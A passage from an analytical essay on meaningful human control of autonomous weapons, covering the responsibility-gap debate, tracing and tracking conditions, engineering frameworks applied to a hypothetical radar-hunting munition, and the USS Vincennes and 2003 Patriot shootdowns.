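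The person who makes this decision needs to know the current situation and how it might change before the weapon strikes, how the weapon will behave, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If she is not convinced that the effects will be lawful, she should postpone or cancel the attack. She can also reduce the uncertainty by shrinking the search area, shortening the mission or choosing targets that do not resemble anything civilian nearby.

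Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand, and that legal duties help to make people responsible. But they think he relies too much on existing practice. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law where it would be used, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure can require a general to assess all this without making her able to do it. Clause (b) is in doubt too, because people who depend on computers for their decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences.

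This criticism is fair, but Roorda does make knowledge of the weapon one of his requirements. He also notes that commanders may, paradoxically, restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one, because they cannot tell how it would respond. He and his critics largely agree about what a commander must know, but they disagree about how safe it is to assume that she knows it.

Roorda's own account of NATO doctrine raises another problem. When a target turns up that the staff have not yet examined, they are supposed to collect more data and get approval before anyone attacks it, a process called dynamic targeting. A weapon that searches for tanks nobody has located seems to skip this step, unless launching it counts as approval in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object that control at the planning stage is of little use for such targets of opportunity, which they find especially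 troubling when civilians are in the area. They also think a single strict rule for every weapon and use would be too restrictive, so Asaro's proposal would not satisfy them either.

The reply to Asaro misses much of his argument, which rests on the right to life and on due process. He thinks that applying the law of war takes human judgment, and that a human must consider the lives at stake before force is used. Even if a machine could distinguish civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would use it to advise soldiers, not to replace their decisions. A general might understand her weapon completely and fully expect to answer for it. Her weapon would then meet the tracing condition, but it could still kill people whose deaths no human had considered individually. Someone who shares Asaro's view of what those people were owed would not think the general's responsibility was enough.

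### One engineer who understands, or many who understand a part

Suppose an engineer at the manufacturer knows that a weapon confuses ambulances with troop carriers. She also knows that people could fairly blame her for this, but her employer never passes on her warning. An operator who has never heard of the problem uses the weapon near a hospital, and it destroys an ambulance. The engineer meets both clauses, so the weapon passes the tracing condition. The condition does not prevent a court martial from blaming the operator.

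The condition requires at least one person in the chain to qualify, so a military could meet it while keeping its operators as a moral crumple zone. To protect operators, it would also need a rule that nobody should be blamed for what a weapon does unless they were in a position to understand the weapon and their own role. The reasoning behind tracing supports such a rule, since the operator in this example resembles the driver whose tea somebody drugged, but the condition does not imply the rule.

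The engineer also has no power to stop the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that people in the chain are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards. But neither clause of the tracing condition mentions the ability to act. Veluwenkamp improves the condition by also requiring the person to have the cognitive and physical capacities their role demands. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* starts from the operator's own thorough understanding of the weapon, so under its framework the engineer's knowledge would not have been enough.

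In other cases the necessary knowledge is divided among several people, and none of them has enough of it. For example, a sensor engineer might know that a weapon's camera works badly in dust. A programmer might know that when the image is poor, the software tends to label any large vehicle as military. An intelligence officer might know that buses use a certain road and that a dust storm is coming. Each expects to answer for their own work, but none realises that the weapon is likely to attack a bus.

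The weapon fails the tracing condition unless somebody was in a position to put these facts together. This seems right, because people who each know only some of the facts would not recognize the danger.

An army could respond by giving one person the job of collecting the pieces of knowledge. That person would need time, access to the engineers and the authority to withhold the weapon from use, or the job would just create a new scapegoat. They would not need to read the code, since clause (a) concerns what the system can do and what effects it may have. Even that is harder to know about a machine-learned system whose workings nobody can interpret.

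### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers deny that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that if a weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and we should also worry about whether it has rights. If it is not, the people behind it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, and no more of a moral problem than any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard thinks talk of a gap is dangerous because it encourages designers and soldiers not to examine their own part in what happened.

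Sparrow would say that his weapon, like a child soldier, falls between these two options. Robillard considers this incoherent, but small children and dogs do seem to make choices they are not fully responsible for. A reader who commented on Robillard's essay raised the more practical objection that even if someone is always responsible in principle, it may be very hard to work out who, especially when many people each contributed a little.

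Johannes Himmelreich denies the gap for a different reason. He accepts that responsibility requires control, which he defines strictly. A commander controls an outcome if it would occur, in all relevantly similar situations, if she gave a certain order, and would not occur if she didn't. Suppose she orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are surrendering. She controlled whether there was a risk of bombing anyone at all, but not whether the weapon bombed those particular soldiers, because in similar situations it might have attacked other targets or none.

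Himmelreich compares this to a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two people at random. The killer does not control which person dies, but he is obviously responsible. The killer has bad intentions and the commander may not, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The leader may not deserve blame, but he has to answer for the decision to take the risk, and perhaps apologise to those who suffered from it.

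This is persuasive about control. But Himmelreich accepts that control is only part of what makes someone responsible, and his treatment of knowledge is less convincing. He thinks commanders can usually foresee mistakes, because armies test their weapons and everyone knows that mistakes happen. Suppose a commander believes her weapon picks the wrong target once in a thousand attacks, but its programmers know the true figure is one in fifty. She would probably expect no mistakes in 200 attacks, but there would be about four. She knew there was a risk but badly underestimated it, and that may determine whether using the weapon was reckless. Knowing the size of the risk is the kind of knowledge clause (a) requires.

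Oimann and Tollon observe that people in this debate often talk past each other because they do not fully state their assumptions about responsibility. Sparrow and Himmelreich seem to be an example. Sparrow was looking for someone we could justly hold responsible for a war crime, while Himmelreich sometimes offers only someone who must explain a decision. A commander could owe the victims' families an explanation without deserving punishment, and the families might reasonably want more than that.

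Veluwenkamp argues that even if there were no responsibility gaps, we would need meaningful human control to ensure that the *correct* person has the control that responsibility requires. In the case of the programmers and the commanders, Robillard could blame the programmers for failing to warn anyone, and Himmelreich could ask the commanders to answer for the risk they took. Both could deny that there is a responsibility gap and still think somebody should have told the commanders how often the weapon fails.

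## Turning the two conditions into engineering requirements

To build a weapon that responds to the relevant human reasons, an engineer needs to know whose reasons count, what the weapon should do when those reasons conflict, and how to check the result. Most attempts to answer these questions concern cars, and many come from Delft University of Technology, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven both worked.

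A hypothetical munition that hunts radars can test how far the research on cars carries over to weapons. A commander draws a box on a map, sets a two-hour time limit, and loads a list of radar signals that the enemy's air defences use. The munition circles inside the box and dives at the first source that matches the list. It detects only radio signals. An operator at a base can send an abort command as long as the radio link works. The research on cars did not analyse such a munition, so applying its ideas here goes beyond what it claimed.

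### Ordering reasons by distance

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, started from the psychologist John Michon's established account of driving, which divides driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvres (when to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). On this account, people control a car to the extent that it responds to them on any of these levels. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought this was too weak, because someone who only chose the destination would count as controlling a car they did not understand.

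The "proximity scale" keeps the idea of levels and adds more distant reasons. It orders human reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Intentions to brake or steer are at the near end, plans such as getting home are further away, and laws and social norms are at the far end. More distant reasons are usually more complex and come earlier. Only the order matters, so a 14-minute delay in sending commands to a vehicle on Mars does not change the scale. The scale also helps to identify the relevant people, since drivers typically hold the nearest reasons and governments some of the most distant.

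In 2016 a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it responded well enough to his nearest reasons. But it failed to respond to a more distant one, his wish to arrive safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it could not recognise that he was not going to intervene. If it had recognised this, it might have slowed down and stopped. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control, if it makes the system respond to more of the reasons that matter. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues that software agents can track near reasons impeccably while failing to track distant ones.

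As an example of how a designer could use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give two rules:

1. Respond to a nearer reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Respond to the nearest reason that the first rule allows.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a driver, John, who wants to drive past a crash. His car takes over, pulls in and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan to go home. Other rules could give drivers more freedom, and they accept that people may reasonably disagree about which reasons a system should track.

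For the munition, the operator's wish to hit a particular radar is a near reason, the commander's plan to clear a path for aircraft is more distant, and the law protecting civilians is more distant still. If the operator directs the munition at an airport's radar, the rules require it not to attack, provided it can recognise the signal as civilian.

But distance is a poor guide to importance. Suppose the operator hears that an ambulance has parked beside the target, and she sends an abort. Her abort conflicts with the commander's plan, which is more distant, so the first rule blocks it. The law is more distant than the plan and would justify her abort, but the munition cannot apply it without being able to detect the ambulance, so it would continue the attack. A designer should therefore make an order to attack pass every check but let an order to stop always take effect. The drawback is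 that an enemy who learned to fake the abort command could protect his radars.

### Four properties

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, looked for requirements that would cover tracing as well as tracking. The group, which included engineers, philosophers and designers, brainstormed ways to satisfy the two conditions and sorted the ideas into four properties:

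1. The system has an explicitly defined domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, and the AI stays within that domain.
2. The humans and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the system, its context and each other's abilities.
3. The relevant humans and AI have the ability and authority to control the system, so that the humans can act on their responsibility.
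4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The defined domain extends an idea from the car industry, where manufacturers specify the roads and conditions in which their automation works. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system *ought* to do. The munition's box, time limit and signal list mostly describe what it can do. Its designers and commanders would have to add that it must not attack, for example, a radar on a hospital roof. Software can keep the munition inside the box by comparing its position with a stored boundary, but it can steer the munition away from the hospital only if somebody has marked the hospital on the map. The group concedes that moral limits are the hardest to enforce and will stay blurred, so humans must be able to decide when to depart from them or not use the system at all.

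Representations are incompatible if, for instance, a driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. With the munition, the mismatch would be about the target. The commander is thinking of an air-defence battery, but the munition has only a pattern of radio pulses. If an airport's radar emits a similar pattern, the munition may destroy it while working as designed. The planning software should therefore show the commander which civilian radars also match the list.

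The requirement about ability and authority is the one aimed at scapegoating. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that people should not be there merely to take the blame when something goes wrong. They adopt an ordering from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues on human–machine systems:

**ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility**

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver with the final say over a car can't use that authority if the car warns of danger only at the last second. A manager who approves software's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has a similar problem.

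Suppose the munition reports its target's position eight seconds before impact. The operator needs six seconds to check the position against a map and press the abort button, and the radio link adds a three-second delay. That makes nine seconds in total, so she has the authority to abort but would be one second too late. The designers could make the munition circle for another ten seconds before diving. If they don't, the army should not hold her responsible for failing to stop the attack.

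This ordering limits what each person can answer for, which gives operators some of the protection that the tracing condition lacks. A designer also needs the tracing condition, because an army could satisfy the ordering by making nobody responsible for anything.

For the links to be explicit, people who make morally significant decisions about a system should be aware at the time that they are responsible for them. Investigators should also be able to identify the human decisions that led to any outcome, which requires records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the tracing condition of 2018. Even good records can't replace understanding. The munition's log might identify the commander who approved the signal list without showing whether she knew which airports it endangered.

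The group holds that a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four does not guarantee such control. Each property is a matter of degree, and the group gives no threshold because how much is enough depends on the context. Its two worked examples are an automated car and a program that assesses job applicants.

### Scoring the people in the chain

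Matching responsibility to ability requires assessing the people involved. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) did this informally for three crashes, including the 2016 Tesla crash. In another, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian six seconds before hitting them. The software determined that the car needed to brake 1.3 seconds before the collision, but Uber had disabled emergency braking, and the system had no function for alerting the driver.

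In all three crashes, the company expected the driver to keep watching and intervene. Calvert and colleagues cite extensive research showing that people who only monitor a system become less aware of what is happening and react more slowly. They think the drivers could fairly easily have understood that others might blame them, but doubt that the drivers could properly judge the car's limits or their own. The drivers therefore had more responsibility than they were able to meet, which is how a moral crumple zone arises.

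*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more systematic method, the "evaluation cascade table". The paper combines this table with a breakdown of the driving system into core components to find where tracing fails. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) says the cascade evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and produces a score.

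The way assessors combine the ratings in any such method can decide the result. Suppose they rate the munition's programmer and commander from 0 to 5 on each clause of the tracing condition. The programmer gets 5 for understanding the weapon and 1 for understanding her own responsibility, while the commander gets 1 and 5. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found a responsibility gap in this case, but averaging gives each person a 3, which looks tolerable, and taking the best rating on each clause gives 5 and 5, which looks perfect.

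The wording of the condition implies a different calculation. Each person's lower rating is the one that counts, and the system gets the score of its best-qualified person:

**tracing score = the highest, across all people, of min(understanding of the weapon, understanding of own responsibility)**

The munition scores 1. Each person's score is the lowest of their ratings, but the chain's score is not the lowest of its members' scores, so adding a badly informed clerk would not reduce it. Veluwenkamp's requirement that the person also be able to act would add a third rating for each person. An engineer who understood everything but had no power to stop an attack would then score 0.

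The formula does not determine whether a score of 3 is enough to launch. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that the literature lacks a scored test with thresholds that assessors could compare across systems and check against a legal standard. It proposes one for cyber weapons that scores understanding, prediction, auditing, override and time, and gives override the most weight. Such weights need to be chosen carefully, because a high score for override could offset an operator's complete lack of understanding. That operator would be in little better a position than the person in Article 36's example who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

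### Who belongs in the chain

A score also depends on which people the assessors consider. Calvert criticises *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* for concentrating on the operator and leaving out others who influence the weapon. Calvert's framework covers any autonomous system and has three levels. The first, closest to the technology, contains the machine, its user and any remote supervisor. The second contains designers, training and the immediate surroundings, and the third contains government, regulators and society.

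Calvert also distinguishes two ways control can improve. Users and learning software can get better through experience, or people further away can deliberately change the software, the training or the rules. Suppose an airport installs a new radar whose signal resembles one on the munition's list. The operator cannot correct this problem through experience, since she may learn of it only after the munition has destroyed the radar. Someone has to find out about the new radar and update the list, and an army using the framework would have to decide who.

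The framework is based on literature about defence, driving and healthcare. It excludes the technical design of tracking, so it is more useful for assigning tasks to people than for working out how a weapon could respond to reasons.

Verdiesen and colleagues developed a framework specifically for autonomous weapons because they thought meaningful human control focused too narrowly on the operator and the weapon. As Calvert summarises it, their "comprehensive human oversight" has three layers: the technology, the people who interact with it, and the institutions that govern it. Each layer applies before, during and after deployment, which makes nine blocks, each containing a component of control.

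Filling in the blocks for the munition shows that human control can be lost during the flight. Before launch, engineers can test the signal list, officers can train, and a ministry can decide whether to approve the weapon. After the flight, engineers can read the logs, the unit can report what happened, and investigators can question the people responsible. But if the enemy jams the radio link mid-flight, neither the operator nor any institution can change what the munition does. Only the technical controls remain, so the controls before launch have to make up for this.

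Amoroso and Tamburrini would handle such differences with "if–then" rules, according to Calvert. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission and where and how it will operate, and the "then" part specifies the kind of human control it needs. The options include confining the weapon to a box, supervising it at all times, and leaving every critical decision to a human. An army could, for instance, let the munition fly unsupervised where the army knows there are no civilian radars, but require a working radio link everywhere else.

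### Requirements for the munition

These ideas are enough to draft a specification for the imaginary munition. The first four requirements in the table concern tracking, and the rest concern tracing and the limits on blame.

| Requirement | Possible test | What the theory leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The munition attacks only inside the box and before the deadline. | Fly it near the boundary while jamming its satellite navigation. | How far it may stray |
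| It attacks the military radars on its list and no civilian ones. | Play it recordings of both in varied conditions, and count the two kinds of error separately. | The acceptable rate of each error |
| It stops when the operator sends an abort. | Send aborts under jamming and measure how many arrive in time. | How many must arrive |
| Commanders launch it only where the risk to people near the radars is acceptable. | Compare the intelligence with what observers find at the sites. | How much risk is acceptable |
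| The commander can predict what the munition will do. | Give her simulated missions, some with misleading civilian signals. | The pass mark |
| She has the time and authority to refuse a launch. | Run exercises in which refusing is the right decision. | How often she must get it right |
| She and the designers understand what others may fairly blame them for. | Interview them. | Which blame is fair |
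| The operator answers only for aborts that she had time to send. | Measure operators' reaction times and the delay on the link. | How many operators must be fast enough |

Engineers could test the requirements about the box, the signals and the abort command with ordinary trials, although demonstrating a very low error rate takes a great many. The recordings should include civilian radars that the munition is unlikely to encounter, because tracking depends on what it would do if it did.

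The munition cannot detect people, so no trial of the munition alone can establish that the risk to them is acceptable. The commander has to make up for this by choosing the box, much as separate cycle lanes make up for a car that cannot deal with cyclists. Her information also goes out of date. If people start gathering beside a radar an hour after launch, a munition with a two-hour limit may still attack the radar.

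The interviews can reveal what people believe about their responsibility, but not whether it would be fair to blame them.

Some of the missing numbers involve a moral choice. Suppose a large box contains two civilian radars, and trials show that the munition has a 1 per cent chance of attacking each one per mission. Over 100 missions, it would hit about two civilian radars and, say, destroy 80 military ones. In a smaller box with only one civilian radar, over 100 missions it would hit about one civilian radar but destroy only 50 military ones. Trials and intelligence can supply these figures, but a commander or a government has to decide whether destroying 30 more military radars is worth hitting one more civilian radar and the people who may be near it.

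### What researchers have tested

Very little of this work is based on experiments. The proximity scale, the four properties and the frameworks of Calvert and Verdiesen are proposals supported by arguments, examples and literature reviews. The crash analyses apply the conditions to real events, but only after the outcome was known.

Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, went further on both conditions. For tracking, Suryana put human reasons into a form that software can evaluate and added a layer that scores a car's possible paths by those reasons. One test case was a car overtaking a cyclist. This is a step towards implementation, but the software has to balance different people's reasons against each other, and Kozlovski's objection about invented precision applies to whatever numbers the designer chooses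 to do that.

Suryana's thesis also includes a simulator experiment, in which 24 people drove with an automated system that silently failed and steered towards a motorcyclist. In one mode, haptic shared control, the driver and the automation could both apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. In the other, traded control, the automation switched off for a second if the driver pushed hard enough. After each drive, participants rated statements about compatible representations, sufficient control and responsibility from 1 to 10. The statements did not cover the moral domain, which was the same in both modes.

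The drivers reacted sooner under shared control. They also rated their control about one point higher, after allowing for differences in behaviour, but their ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly between the modes. Improving people's ability to intervene may therefore do little to make them feel more responsible, although a larger study could find an effect this one missed.

The researchers had also predicted 15 links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings, but the data supported only one. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. The lack of support for the other 14 is only weak evidence against them, because the sample was small. The participants were aged 23 to 36, came from a university community, and controlled only the steering.

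Suryana concludes that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. A record of the munition operator's fast reactions would not show that she understood the weapon or what she might have to answer for. Her own ratings could also mislead, because she could feel in control of a munition that was no longer receiving her commands.

Studies of drivers also cannot establish how soldiers would perform in combat. *White paper* (2026), which discusses how to transfer civilian research to defence, calls meaningful human control a requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It recommends studies with military operators in 2029–2030, using the communications they would have in operation. If researchers tested the munition's abort button only over a perfect radio link, they could miss failures caused by enemy jamming.

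## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. Tapes from the ship's Aegis system, the US Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles, show that the airliner was climbing the whole time.

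The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. He could compare the tapes with the crew's testimony, but he did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage. The public version also omits names and many passages.

### The minutes before launch

The Iran-Iraq War had spread to shipping in the Persian Gulf, where American warships were escorting tankers. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake. Afterwards the Navy told its commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday.

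On the morning of 3 July, an Iranian gunboat fired at or near the *Vincennes*'s helicopter, and Captain Will Rogers took the ship towards the boats at high speed. This brought the ship into Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders, according to *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history (Cox, 2018). The first public version of the inquiry left out the incursion. At 06:43 Greenwich time the *Vincennes* opened fire on the boats.

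Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, at 06:47. The Vincennes's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away, heading towards the ship, and the crew labelled it an unknown aircraft and a presumed enemy.

Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Military and civilian aircraft both used Mode III codes, but only military aircraft used Mode II. The airliner sent a Mode III code throughout. But at about 06:50 the sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

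Fogarty worked out how this probably happened. The sailor had selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airport. His transponder read-out accepted replies only from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the airliner moved. He did not adjust it for almost 90 seconds, so the read-out was still picking up replies from around Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground was probably sending them. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

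Meanwhile one of the ship's two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, the room where the crew followed the battle. An officer there jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. The ship repeatedly broadcast warnings on distress frequencies, but nobody answered. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the international distress frequency.

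Rogers had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held off when it reached that distance. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, one of the ship's operators, began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was losing altitude. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire, and he turned the firing key himself. The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

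### What Aegis recorded and what the captain heard

| | What Aegis recorded | What was hard to see | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Only the airliner's Mode III code | The separate read-out could show another aircraft's reply | A military code, and so an F-14 |
| Altitude | A steady climb | The large screens could not show current altitude | Correct figures until about 15 miles, then a descent |
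| Route | 3.35 miles from the centre of an airway 20 miles wide | A large screen showed the airway as a single line | Apparently, that the aircraft had left its route |

The senior officers sat in front of four large screens, which showed each aircraft's position and course. To find its altitude, they had to look at a small read-out on a console, which listed it with the range, speed and other figures. The list did not include a rate of climb, so an operator had to compare successive altitudes to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Rogers did not usually use his read-out, because he thought the operators were better trained to read it. His own screen was set to the gunboats.

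Fogarty could not fully explain the reports of descent. He suggested, among other possibilities, that the coordinator read out ranges and others took them for altitudes, or that the coordinator himself confused the two. Such a mistake is plausible because when the airliner was 12 miles away, it was at 12,370 feet. Both figures began with 12, but the range was falling while the altitude rose.

Fogarty also consulted a Navy medical team and concluded that stress may have led the coordinator to distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". But as Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, the same medical team, according to Rogers's memoir, thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate consoles would all misperceive the data in the same way. Five psychologists later told Congress that stress had contributed,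 but they relied on Fogarty's report, so their testimony adds little independent support.

However, one person's confident report over the shared voice circuits could have shaped what the others thought they saw, so the crew's five mistakes may not have been independent. Some memories also came from after the missiles hit. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to its altitude 33 seconds after impact, when it was falling into the sea.

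### The reassigned track number

Another explanation involves the numbers that ships give to the aircraft they are following. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, reconstructed the sequence, partly from interviews with Rogers:

1. The *Vincennes* gave the airliner the number 4474.
2. A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, reported the same aircraft over a data link as 4131.
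3. Aegis recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft and kept 4131, without alerting the operators.
4. Another ship gave the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending over the Gulf of Oman.
5. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Someone typed in the old number and reported the A-6's descent.

Cox tells this story as fact, but the evidence is mixed. Fogarty's timeline includes the change of number and shows that a console operator selected track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. That aircraft, the A-6, was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 360. Two of the crew later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, much closer to the A-6's speed than to the airliner's.

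However, the evidence that Rogers asked about track 4474 is his own later account, and he had an obvious interest in explaining the mistake. The coordinator whose reports of descent preceded the launch remembered noticing the change of track number. In the timeline, track 4474 also disappears from the system forty seconds after the operator selected it, so live data from the A-6 is very unlikely to have produced the last reports of descent. Confusion between the two tracks may have started the belief that the aircraft was descending, but it probably does not explain everything the crew reported.

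Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft had the number 4131 at once, but this leaves open whether someone looked up 4474 by mistake. Rogers said the investigators had heard about the track numbers, but Roberts found no sign that they had used the information in their report. Whether or not anyone made this mistake that day, a system that changes an aircraft's number without notifying the people using it makes the mistake more likely.

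### Which facts failed to reach the decision

The tracking condition was proposed thirty years after the shootdown. Neither Fogarty nor these later studies used it, so applying it here is a new interpretation of their evidence.

To meet the tracking condition, the ship and crew together had to respond differently to an attacking fighter and an airliner. Rogers fired at a climbing Airbus, as he surely would have fired at an F-14 diving towards him. The radar tracked the aircraft's altitude, but the decision to fire did not depend on it.

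In the final half-minute, Rogers never learned that the aircraft was climbing or that Aegis had no military code for it. He also never heard from the captain of the *Sides*, who was watching the same aircraft and had decided it was not a threat. Cox says the captain thought it was an airliner, but assumed the *Vincennes* had better information and kept his assessment to himself. Rogers's own officer did warn him that the aircraft might be commercial, but Rogers did not change his mind.

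Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that better information would have made a difference. He argued that a fighter could use a civilian code, fly along an airway and attack from 13,000 feet. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal.

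Crowe's view is hard to reconcile with Rogers's decision to hold his fire at 20 miles. According to Crist, Rogers waited because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's electronics, so he might also have waited if he had known that the aircraft was climbing.

But if Crowe was right, a better screen would not have saved the airliner, and the failure of tracking began when commanders sent the ship to fight beside an airway. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and Fogarty found that Navy ships had too little information about the flights' schedules and routes. The ships' weapons could also hit targets too far away for their sensors to identify reliably. He recommended that airliners climb to 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, because a ship would be unlikely to see a plane at that height as a threat. Like the separate lanes for cyclists, this would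 change the surroundings to make up for the system's limits.

### Who understood the display, and who would answer for it

Rogers comes close to satisfying the tracing condition. He commanded the ship, had taken part in its training, and could have learned what its screens could not show. He also knew he would have to answer for a decision to fire. If that is enough, the *Vincennes* met the condition, and meeting it did not prevent the deaths of 290 people.

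Rogers may not have met the tracing condition as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restated it, because their version requires technical as well as moral understanding, and he left much of the technical side to his operators. They may not have fully understood it either. Fogarty asked the Navy to ensure operators knew the advantages and drawbacks of the transponder read-out's settings, which suggests he doubted they all did. His published findings do not establish whether anyone in the room knew both that the read-out could pick up the wrong aircraft and that track numbers could change without warning.

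Knowing that he would be answerable may also have made Rogers more likely to fire. He would have to answer for shooting down an airliner, but also for letting a fighter hit his ship, and the attack on the *Stark* had shown the danger of waiting. Understanding that others may blame them does not make people cautious if they expect more blame for holding fire.

### What the Navy changed and whom it blamed

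Fogarty made several recommendations for the equipment and training:

- The Navy should reassess the large screens so that they could show altitude.
- It should look for a way to make the transponder read-out follow the selected aircraft automatically.
- It should find out why the voice circuit had deteriorated under heavy use.
- Crews should practise with simulated airliners flying close to hostile targets.

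Crowe added that the large screens might show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. A designer applying the tracking condition could have arrived at most of these changes before the ship sailed, by asking how the captain would learn that an approaching aircraft was climbing. But Fogarty arrived at them without the condition, by comparing the tapes with the testimony. His published recommendations do not include an alert for changed track numbers.

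Fogarty recommended no discipline, but Crist decided to send a letter of censure to Rogers's main adviser on air warfare, who had passed on the reports of descent without checking them. A quick look at the read-out in front of him would have shown the altitude rising. Crowe thought the officer's conduct was not culpable, and that such a letter, which is supposed to be private, could not serve its purpose after so much publicity. The Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had the letter withdrawn. According to Cox, Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

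In 1996 the United States agreed to a $131.8 million settlement with Iran. Briscoe reported in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* that $61.8 million of this was for the families of the Iranian dead. The Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal (1996) recorded that the settlement also covered unrelated claims, including money in bank accounts. The two governments then ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice.

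The idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits the crew's case. Before the inquiry's findings came out, an official told the *Los Angeles Times* that there had been "no problems with Aegis" (*Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing*). Crowe likewise wrote that the system had performed as designed. These statements protected the technology's reputation, even though the inquiry recommended changing its displays.

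But the crew had more power to prevent the disaster than Elish's term implies. Rogers had the authority to hold fire, unlike an operator whose weapon is set to engage automatically, as happened with the Patriot missile system in 2003. He had also chosen to chase the gunboats into Iranian waters, a decision not caused by anything on the ship's displays. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude in front of him. They had only minutes to act, in the middle of a gun battle, which excuses a good deal but does not mean they were powerless.

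The Navy did not scapegoat the crew either. It acknowledged their mistakes but held that nobody on the ship was culpable, and Crowe argued that Iran was mainly responsible because it let an airliner fly into a battle. The victims' families received money, but no American officer was punished. Some of the people involved had enough control to answer for at least part of what happened, and their superiors decided not to hold them responsible, so this was not the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow feared.

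## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice misidentified allied aircraft as enemy missiles. The soldiers operating the batteries believed the reports, and Patriot missiles destroyed both aircraft, killing three airmen. These errors began in the machine, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had misunderstood correct data from their computers about the airliner.

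A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station with two operators. Its software classifies each object the radar detects, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and shows it as a symbol on a screen (Bode and Watts 2021, *Meaning-less Human Control*). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system.

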